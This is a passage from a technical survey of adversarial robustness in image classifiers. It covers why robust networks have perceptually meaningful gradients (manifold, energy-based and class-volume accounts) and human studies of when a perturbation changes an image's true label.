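The ratio ρ₁ compares how much the classifier's output changes under the off-manifold part of the noise with how much it changes under the full noise. A low value means the classifier is robust off the manifold relative to its overall robustness. The ratio ρ₂ is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. The equivalence theorem shows that the two ratios become equal for Gaussian noise as its standard deviation σ goes to zero.

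The proof uses the approximation f(x+u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·u, which holds for very small noise u. The average square of ∇f(x)·u is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. For the off-manifold part of the noise alone, the average square is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves ρ₂. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 1 off it, both ratios are 1/(9+1), or 10%.

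A classifier that responds little to off-manifold noise must have a gradient that points mostly along the manifold, so an attacker who follows the gradient changes the picture in the ways that natural pictures vary. A gradient would be unlikely to point this way by chance. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Srinivas and colleagues estimated tangent spaces with 128 dimensions out of 3,072, so a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off such a manifold.

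#### From natural directions to another class

A gradient along the manifold could still just darken the sky. To explain why it shows features of a class, Srinivas and colleagues looked at the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one for someone who knows exactly how likely each image is in each class. For two classes, "bird" and "airplane", their formula for its gradient reduces to

$$\nabla \log p(\text{bird}\mid x) = p(\text{airplane}\mid x)\,\big[\nabla\log p(x\mid \text{bird})-\nabla\log p(x\mid\text{airplane})\big]$$

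The bracket contains the direction that makes x a more typical bird picture, minus the direction that makes it a more typical airplane picture. Both directions lie along the manifold, so their difference does too. Anything they have in common cancels. For example, if birds and airplanes appear against the same range of skies, the sky's contribution cancels, and only changes that turn an airplane into a bird remain.

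Srinivas and colleagues called the label-dependent part of an image the signal and the rest the distractor. They proved that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold, the manifold formed by the signal alone. They also hypothesised that people recognise gradients as meaningful if and only if the gradients lie on this manifold. The split between signal and distractor is not always useful. Ordinary MNIST has a blank background and so no distractor, and in datasets with many varied classes the background often reveals the label.

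A Bayes-optimal classifier's output is undefined off the manifold, because no class produces images there. Srinivas and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming a slightly noisy version of the data, which gives every image some probability, much as diffusion models do.

This need not conflict with the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where the Bayes-optimal classifier uses the weak features and is not robust. The toy data has noise in every direction, so it has no off-manifold directions, and a classifier can be robust off the manifold and still fail against small changes along it. The two accounts also differ on what a standard network picks up. In the toy problem, the fragile features predict the label, and experiments that train networks on relabelled adversarial examples (covered later, with poisons that use no trigger) support this for photographs. Off-manifold sensitivity,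 by contrast, need not carry any information about the class. Standard networks could well have both kinds of sensitivity.

#### Why robust training might produce this

Adversarial training and similar methods penalise sensitivity equally in all directions, so it is not obvious why they should reduce off-manifold sensitivity more. Srinivas and colleagues argued from the case of gradient-norm regularisation, which adds the squared length of the gradient to the training loss. This squared length is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part lowers accuracy because it makes the classes harder to tell apart. The off-manifold part should therefore shrink first, since no training image lies in those directions and reducing it does not lower accuracy.

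Standard training has no such pressure. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. This is much harder in adversarial training, where the loss depends on the gradients because the attack uses them.

The argument is exact for linear models. Weight decay, the linear counterpart of gradient-norm regularisation, gives a weight vector w that is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs lie in a subspace, so does w, and a perturbation perpendicular to that subspace has no effect on the score. Because w is a weighted sum of training images, so is the worst ℓ2 perturbation from the start of this section, ε·w/‖w‖₂, with some images given negative weights.

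#### What the measurements show

To test this on real networks, Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient-norm regularisation, randomised smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training, and varied the strength of each. They estimated the tangent space at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. Then they added random on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of a fixed size and measured how much the output changed.

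To quantify how meaningful the gradients looked, they also compared each one with the score from a diffusion model, which is the direction in pixel space that makes an image more probable. They measured the visual similarity with LPIPS, which compares an image-recognition network's responses to two pictures and matches human similarity judgements fairly well.

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Match with diffusion score |
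|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, starts above on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

The pattern was consistent across training methods. The steep loss of accuracy in the last regime is expected from the argument about the two parts of the gradient. On ImageNet-64 (ImageNet shrunk to 64×64 pixels), the match with the diffusion score also rose with robustness and then fell for excessively robust networks. So more robustness doesn't always make gradients more meaningful, which may be part of why Kaur and colleagues saw no clear improvement in their images when they made an already smoothed network more robust.

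The diffusion score describes the whole image, including the background, so it can't show whether gradients follow the signal in particular. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues made images that each contained an MNIST digit and a letter "A". Because the "A" was in every image, it gave no information about the class. A standard ResNet was already less sensitive to noise on the "A" than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for an adversarially trained one. This supports the signal hypothesis, but on a very easy dataset.

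#### How far the explanation reaches

The equivalence theorem holds for vanishingly small noise, so it does not directly cover large-budget adversarial examples. Srinivas and colleagues noted that extending it to larger noise requires assumptions about the manifold's curvature. A large step off a strongly curved manifold can land on another part of it, where the classifier should change its answer. They expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the property to hold at somewhat larger distances, but did not prove this.

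Curvature can also take the attack path off the manifold. On a circle of radius r, one step of length ε along the tangent ends about ε²/(2r) outside the circle, while n steps of length ε/n, each along the local tangent, end about ε²/(2rn) outside it. PGD's many small steps could therefore keep a large perturbation close to the manifold, but only if the gradient is still parallel to the manifold at points slightly off it. The theorem doesn't cover those points, and the measurements above don't settle the question either, because they took gradients at natural images.

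The other gap is that Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous explanation of why robust training makes networks robust off the manifold. They list this as a limitation and offer only the arguments above and experiments consistent with them. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) already cites their account as a reason for using adversarially trained networks to define distances between images.

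### Training for aligned gradients

The equivalence theorem also runs the other way, so a classifier whose gradients point along the manifold should be robust to small off-manifold noise. Ganz and colleagues tested a related idea, that training for perceptually aligned gradients would make a classifier robust to attack. They used the same penalty as for their vision transformer, which compares the classifier's gradient for each class t with a reference gradient g:

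$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{t}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_t,\; g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ganz and colleagues' simplest references pointed from the image toward some representative of class t. They computed the more principled one from a diffusion model by subtracting the general score from the class-specific score. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of log p(t | x), the quantity that Srinivas and colleagues analysed for the Bayes-optimal classifier. In effect, Ganz and colleagues trained a network to imitate that classifier's gradients.

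The table gives their results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies from AutoAttack.

| Reference gradient | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Toward one arbitrary image of the class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Toward the average image of the class | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Toward the nearest image of the class | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
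| From a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| None (ℓ2 adversarial training) | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

Although the diffusion-guided network was never trained on perturbed images, it kept 30.4% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, compared with 18.8% for the adversarially trained network. But at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, it kept only 1.9%, while a network with ℓ∞ adversarial training kept 8.0%. On STL, a dataset with just 5,000 training images, the diffusion-guided network kept 66.0% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 46.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

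These results suggest that meaningful gradients are more than a side effect of adversarial training. They are weaker evidence that gradients must be meaningful to people for a model to be robust. Pointing every gradient for a class toward a single arbitrary photograph still gave 46.6% robust accuracy, even though one photograph is a crude guide to what a class such as "bird" looks like. Robustness may depend mostly on keeping the gradient among directions that connect real images. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points, so some of the robustness could come from a simpler classifier.

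### Classifiers as energy functions

Another explanation starts from the fact that robust classifiers can generate pictures from scratch. An energy-based model assigns every image an energy, with low energy for probable images and high energy for improbable ones. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) popularised reading an ordinary classifier this way. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, applied the idea to adversarial training. They took f(x)_k, the classifier's raw score for class k, and defined

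$$E(x,y) = -f(x)_y, \qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_k \exp f(x)_k$$

The cross-entropy loss is then exactly E(x, y) − E(x), where E(x, y) measures how improbable the image is as an example of class y and E(x) measures how improbable it is overall.

During adversarial training, the attack searches near a real image for points where the loss for the correct label is high. These points tend to have high energy E(x, y), which the weight update then lowers. Zhu and colleagues found that the energy rose and fell in this way throughout 50 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. Training left the energy low and fairly flat around real images. In a standard network, the energy was steep around real images and its low regions were elsewhere, so following the gradient toward lower energy led away from natural images.

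If this is right, any method that lowers the energy around real images should help produce recognisable features, even if it doesn't use adversarial attacks. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on images with added random noise. At a noise level of 8/255, the pictures generated from the classifier were hard to recognise. At 16/255 the shape of a ship was visible, and at 24/255 cars, birds and ships were recognisable. Random noise needs to be stronger than adversarial noise because most of it points in directions that barely raise the energy. Consistent with this, Kaur and colleagues found that randomised smoothing, which also trains on noisy images, gives meaningful large-budget perturbations.

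The account also explains why Kaur and colleagues got more convincing adversarial examples by raising the raw score of the class than by using the cross-entropy loss. Raising the raw score means following E(x, y) alone, which also gave Zhu and colleagues better pictures. They found that E(x) rose and fell erratically during adversarial training, so its gradient may add noise unrelated to the class.

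A weakness of this explanation is that the training objective does not fix the energies. Adding the same function of x to every raw score shifts E(x, y) and E(x) by the same amount, which changes neither the loss nor the attack. Two robust classifiers with identical predictions can therefore have very different energies. Zhu and colleagues measured low, flat energy in practice, but the objective does not require it, and they called it a by-product. They designed a method that optimises it directly, which raised the Inception Score of the generated images, a standard measure of quality and variety, from 7.50 to 8.80. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training for both classification and generation, to avoid the instability of earlier joint models.

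Later papers appear to disagree about whether adversarial examples have high or low energy. Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found that untargeted adversarial examples are very likely under the classifier's implicit model of images, contrary to the common assumption that they leave the manifold. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, found that untargeted attacks produce images with lower energy than the originals, while targeted attacks do the opposite. If these findings concern the overall energy E(x), they are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues, because an untargeted attack can raise E(x, y) − E(x) by raising E(x, y), lowering E(x), or both. An image that is probable according to the classifier need not look natural, so these findings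 are not strong evidence against the off-manifold account.

### The size of a class in image space

The most recent explanation concerns all the images that a network assigns to a class, including those far from any photograph. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. Despite the name, the definition doesn't involve human perception, and the set may consist mostly of static.

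To sample from it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and estimate how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. Their main estimate is the participation ratio,

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If all the variance lies along one direction the ratio is 1, and if it is equal in all 3,072 directions of CIFAR-10 the ratio is 3,072. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives only a lower bound for sets with this many dimensions.

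| Images | Participation ratio | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Natural ImageNet images of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

CLIP gave a similar result, with over 135,000 dimensions, and the figure was no lower for a real description such as "a photo of a bedroom" than for a string of random letters. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, which is where the phrase "exponential misalignment" in the title comes from. The paper proposes that adversarial examples exist because each class fills so much of image space that every image lies close to every class.

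Salvatore and colleagues derived two predictions from this: more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and random images should lie farther from such manifolds. Both held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness, and the same trends appeared on ImageNet. However, the two tests overlap, because a short distance almost guarantees a high dimension. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, the samples are still nearly random noise, which has a participation ratio close to the maximum. The evidence is also correlational, and the networks differ in architecture and training data as well as robustness.

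Salvatore and colleagues present their theory as an alternative to several others. They argue that non-robust features alone do not explain why the whole perceptual manifold shrinks in robust networks. They also point out that adversarial examples exist on the image manifold, so poor behaviour off the manifold can't fully explain them.

Salvatore and colleagues' account is harder to reconcile with that of Srinivas and colleagues. Both treat standard networks' behaviour away from natural images as a problem that robust training reduces. But a network that never responded to off-manifold changes would have a perceptual manifold of very high dimension, because one could alter a confidently classified image in all those directions without lowering the network's confidence. For the dimension to be low, the network must lose confidence as images become unnatural. Both accounts can be true if robust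 networks respond little to off-manifold changes close to a photograph but become less confident farther out. Srinivas and colleagues measured only the response close to photographs, while Salvatore and colleagues mostly measured the loss of confidence farther out.

The samples show that the dimension doesn't decide whether large-budget perturbations look like another class. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 produced only unrecognisable samples, with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. Recognisable dogs and horses appeared for a network with 60.0% robust accuracy, in classes with ratios around 300, and the most convincing samples came from a network with 71.1%, in classes with ratios between 80 and 140. Yet Aggarwal and colleagues got recognisable large-budget examples from a network with only 4.5% robust accuracy at the same budget. The most likely reason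 is the starting point. An attack on a photograph begins on the image manifold, where a robust network's gradients are most meaningful, and the photograph supplies an object with edges and a background to reshape. Random noise has no such object or background. Salvatore and colleagues also stopped as soon as the network was 90% confident, while a large-budget attack keeps going.

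## At what budget does the correct label itself change?

An ε-ball limits how far a perturbed image may lie from the original, but the correct label depends on what the perturbed image shows. At the large budgets described above, a frog can turn into a deer, so the original label stops being correct somewhere between zero and those budgets. That point determines whether a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake, and whether a poisoned image still matches its label.

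### Unchanged, ambiguous and changed images

A perturbed picture of a frog may still clearly show a frog, may show something people can't name, or may clearly show a deer. If a classifier answers "deer", it is wrong in the first case and right in the third, while the second has no correct answer to compare with. Benchmarks of robust accuracy count "deer" as an error in all three cases because they compare the answer with the label of the original image.

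Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made the problem precise with a labelling oracle O. This is an idealised human judge who gives every possible image its true class, or the symbol ⊥ if it belongs to no class. For an image x with label y, the smallest perturbation that produces another class has size

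$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

If the budget is below ε*(x), the ball may contain ambiguous images but none of another class. A larger budget puts at least one image of another class in the ball, and a classifier that predicts y throughout the ball misclassifies that image. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance adversarial example, because the prediction stays the same when the correct label changes. They call the more familiar kind, where the prediction changes but the correct label doesn't, a sensitivity adversarial example.

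The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether it changes the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an ℓ2 perturbation of 19. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size was imperceptible. A classifier should ignore the noise and respond to the pineapple, but any ℓ2 budget that allows one also allows the other.

A distance measure would solve this if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it and one labelled example per class could classify every image correctly by finding the nearest example.

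In experiments, people take the place of the oracle. Their answers depend on how long they see the image and which options the experimenter offers, so an answer can change even when the correct class has not.

### Human responses to perturbations from standard networks

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten ImageNet networks at once with an ℓ∞ budget of 32 on the 0–255 scale. None of the networks was adversarially trained. They added a first layer to each network that blurred the image as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog".

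As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps its overall statistics but breaks its alignment with the picture. In the cat and dog group, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on adversarial images than on the controls.

They also ran a test, at a budget of 40, in which neither answer choice was right. For example, a participant might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the adversarial class more than half the time in all three groups of classes, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

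Elsayed and colleagues argued that the true class had not changed, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. They mostly relied on readers to check this by looking at the pictures. Their claim is supported by a later test in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit. Participants made errors on 13.5% of adversarial images and 8.9% of controls, so a perturbation of 32 levels made using standard networks left most answers correct.

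Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, also without a time limit and with nearly 400 participants per experiment. They apparently attacked standard networks. In one experiment, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, for example an omelette, one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". They had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. At a budget of 2, participants chose in line with the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

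The human bias grew with the budget and averaged between 5 and 7 percentage points above chance. However, participants made relatively few errors when asked to name the object in a single image, even at a budget of 16. The experiment shows that people can detect a faint trace of the adversarial class when nothing else distinguishes two images, but the correct label for a picture of an omelette with such a trace is still "omelette".

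When participants compared perturbations from a vision transformer and a convolutional network at a budget of 16, they more often chose the transformer's image as the better example of the adversarial class. The transformer's perturbations followed edges more closely.

Psychologists had earlier disagreed about how far people and networks agree on adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often anticipate a machine's label, even for images resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found the agreement weak and variable, and attributed much of it to educated guesses based on colour and the short list of answers. With these factors controlled, agreement fell to near chance. Even the 2019 result provides little evidence about correct labels, since someone can guess that a machine would call a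 patch of static a "centipede" without seeing a centipede.

### Human responses to perturbations from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran the most direct human test of the large-budget effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They compared one standard 50-layer ResNet with three that were adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The images came from Restricted ImageNet, which Tsipras and colleagues had also used. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds with no mask and chose one of nine classes. Gaziv and colleagues corrected the results for each participant's rate of random answers.

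The main budget was an ℓ2 length of 30. Spread over an image's 150,528 values, this is about 20 levels per value, and it is less than a quarter of the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. With untargeted attacks on the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of participants' answers no longer matched the original class. With targeted attacks, participants chose the adversarial class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

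The standard network's perturbations barely disrupted people's answers and did not move them toward the chosen class. Neither did blending the image with a real photograph of that class within the same budget. The 60% figure therefore depended on using perturbations generated from the robust network. Tsipras and colleagues said that people could "often" mistake such images for another class at a budget of 40, and the 60% figure measures how often this happened at a budget of 30.

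Short viewing does not seem to explain the result, since the disruption was largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. But participants could not answer "none of these", so the 90% includes an unknown number of ambiguous pictures. The 60% may also overestimate how many images truly changed class. When the attack started from random noise, participants chose the adversarial class 70% of the time, even though the attack often failed to produce convincing images for some classes.

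People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network of the same kind did to be disrupted to the same degree. This supports the earlier observation that a robust classifier changes its answer over some range of budgets where a person still sees the original object.

The training budget also mattered. The share of participants choosing the adversarial class passed 10% at an attack budget of about 9 for the network trained at 3, and about 11 for the one trained at 10. The network trained at 1 was much less effective. Aggarwal and colleagues, judging by eye, had seen recognisable classes even at very small training budgets, so a few good example images may not show large differences in how often the effect works.

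#### Changes within the usual benchmark budget

Gaziv and colleagues found strong effects only at budgets well above the training budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that the correct label of some images changed at the training budget itself. They trained a very robust CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ran AutoAttack on the 10,000 test images at the same budget. The attack fooled the network on 2,629 images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled these images and rated their confidence, with no time limit for the human raters.

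Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of those that fooled the network and 7.3% of the test set. They called 39% of the invalid images (roughly 280) deceptive, meaning that the network and a majority of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. The rest were ambiguous. Most researchers treat the budget that produced these images as harmless.

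The sample was only three human raters from one team, and the attack did not cause all their errors. The published averages imply that they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly and between 85% and 89% of the clean versions. About a third of their errors would probably have occurred anyway, because CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and some are hard to recognise.

The table puts the human experiments side by side, with ℓ∞ budgets on the 0–255 scale.

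| Experiment | Source of perturbations | Budget | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten standard networks | ℓ∞ 32 | 63–71 ms, then masks | More errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Apparently standard networks | ℓ∞ 2–16 | Unlimited | Small bias when comparing two images |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Standard ResNet-50 | ℓ2 30, about 20 levels per value | 200 ms | Very little disruption |
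| Gaziv and colleagues | ResNet-50 trained at ℓ2 3 | ℓ2 30, about 20 levels per value | 200 ms | 90% disrupted; 60% moved to a chosen class |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Very robust CIFAR-10 network | ℓ∞ 8 | Unlimited | 727 of 10,000 test images invalid |

No single budget separates perturbations that preserve the correct label from those that change it. A 32-level perturbation computed on standard networks usually leaves the object recognisable, while an 8-level perturbation computed on a robust network can sometimes make it look like a different object. The two cases also differ in image size, and a small CIFAR-10 image has less detail that conflicts with a new shape.

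The budget at which the label changes also depends on the image's contrast. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that low-contrast images took on another class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. This makes sense because a change of 16 levels can redraw a faint outline but hardly alters a black shape on a white background. The evidence is again a set of example images.

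Addepalli and colleagues treated perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible and therefore unable to change the correct label. They considered 16/255 a mixed case and found that 32/255 changed the class in many images. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they put the imperceptible limit at 4/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' results contradict the claim about 8/255 for a minority of images. They attacked a much more robust network, which may have let them find perturbations that the earlier attack missed.

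### Distances between classes

One argument for the usual budgets is based on the distances between images in the datasets. If the closest frog and deer in a dataset are far apart, a small ball around the frog cannot reach the deer. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset, on the 0–1 scale, and half that distance in the last column.

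| Dataset | Typical attack budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy ones. In every dataset, the smallest distance between images of different classes is at least three times the typical budget, so the balls around them do not overlap.

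Yang and colleagues call classes r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. They proved that, for such data, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and keeps its answer under every perturbation up to r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. An unaltered frog image is at distance 0 from the frog class and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the frog class is still closer than r, every other class is still farther than r, and the answer stays "frog".

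Yang and colleagues used this result to challenge the idea that robustness must reduce accuracy. The two classes overlap in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, but the classes in these image datasets do not. Yang and colleagues therefore attributed the trade-off seen in practice to training methods, which fail to make networks smooth enough or to make them generalise well enough. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy.

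The theorem covers only the labels of images in the data distribution, though, not how a person would label the other images in the ball. The proof constructs a classifier that labels every point within r of a frog image "frog". If one of those points looks like a deer, the classifier mislabels it but still counts as robust under the formal definition.

MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so two digits of different classes nearly always have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other. That one pixel is enough to make the ℓ∞ distance between them large. But people can read a digit without full contrast. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade the white strokes to 60% brightness and draw new ones at 40%. The result may look like a new digit even though it is far from every real example of that digit.

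Yang and colleagues also noted that they measured only the available images, not the full distribution. Images that look like both a dog and a cat may exist but be too rare to appear in a carefully selected dataset. Class separation therefore shows that a classifier could score well on these benchmarks at these budgets, but not that ε*(x) is larger than the budget.

### Robust classifiers that keep an outdated label

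Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations within the budget that change the correct label of MNIST digits. They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks were robust at non-negligible budgets. Their attack, which needs no network, slightly shifts and rotates training images of other digits and selects the one closest to the test digit. That image supplies the pattern for the perturbation. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

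Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original.

| Perturbation | Automatic attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These rates are lower bounds on how many digits can change class, since a better attack could find more. The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the search method matters. Tsipras and colleagues trained their MNIST network under ℓ∞ at the lower budget, 0.3, which is within the radius of 0.369 that Yang and colleagues' theorem covers. Training for complete robustness at 0.3 therefore means training the network to mislabel some perturbed versions of at least a fifth of the digits.

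In another version of the attack, the budget limited how many pixels could change but not by how much. This version succeeded on 55 of 100 digits and changed a median of 25 pixels in those 55.

#### Failures despite certified robustness

Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the digits whose labels had changed. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label on 33% of them, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%, though the robust network was not trained for a budget that large. The robust network did worse because it kept its original answer, as it had been trained to do.

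A proof of robustness does not prevent this, because it can guarantee the original label at a budget where that label is often wrong. One 2019 defence came with a correct proof that its accuracy on MNIST was at least 87% under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

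The problem grew steadily with the training budget. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse on these examples than an undefended one. A network trained at 0.2 was also more vulnerable than an undefended one to invariance attacks at budgets of 0.3 and above. Ordinary robustness, by contrast, falls off quickly beyond the training budget.

#### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

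A network trained on MNIST can learn to ignore real changes of class without scoring badly on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explained this with overly robust features, which predict the label in a particular dataset and persist under large perturbations but do not define the class. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an eight in MNIST, and ℓ∞ noise of 0.4 does not remove that signal, but a person would not define an eight by its number of bright pixels.

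Such features are useful because MNIST digits are centred, upright and similar in style, which lets many accidental patterns correlate with the label. Tramèr and colleagues disrupted some of these patterns by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

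It is less clear how much of this carries over to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues argued that the trade-off applies to any task where the distance does not match human perception, and that it was hard to see on other tasks because no network was robust enough. They noted that some researchers already trained CIFAR-10 networks at 32/255, a budget at which Tsipras and colleagues had turned one class into another. They also cited a 2018 finding that ℓ∞ noise of 25/255 could reliably fool people on CIFAR-10.

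### Training beyond the safe range

Addepalli and colleagues wanted robustness at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a budget large enough to change the class of some images. They call a perturbed image oracle-invariant if people still give it the original label and oracle-sensitive if people give it a different one. Ideally, a classifier would keep its prediction on oracle-invariant images and follow the new human label on oracle-sensitive ones. The researchers set no requirement for images that people can't label.

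Ordinary adversarial training does not make this distinction. It may perturb an image of a frog until it looks partly like a deer, then train the network to answer "frog". This gives the network conflicting information about frogs and deer, which reduces its accuracy on clean images. In their tests, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%.

Asking people to label perturbed images during training would take far too long, so Addepalli and colleagues used two automatic substitutes. Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, is close to ordinary adversarial training until the budget has grown to three-quarters of its maximum, and then it alternates between two kinds of update.

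For the first kind, the attacker tries to fool the network under a penalty on perceptual distance, measured with LPIPS on a robust network. This should produce perturbations that don't change the object, and the network learns to keep its prediction when they are added.

For the second kind, the attacker computes a perturbation δ̂ at an equal or larger budget, with no such penalty, and cuts it back to the current budget to get δ. The network f then learns to match a mixture of two of its own predictions:

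$$\text{target for } x+\delta \;=\; \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x+\hat\delta)$$

If the network predicts frog for x and deer for x + δ̂, and α is 0.7, the target is 70% frog and 30% deer. The network's prediction can replace a person's because its large-budget perturbations tend to look like the class it predicts.

The table compares 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. The gradient attack is a strong attack related to PGD. The random-search attack uses no gradients and, according to Addepalli and colleagues, mostly doesn't change the label a human would give.

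| Training | Clean accuracy | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Random-search attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training at 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| Standard adversarial training at 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| Oracle-aligned training | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Oracle-aligned training without both substitutes | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |

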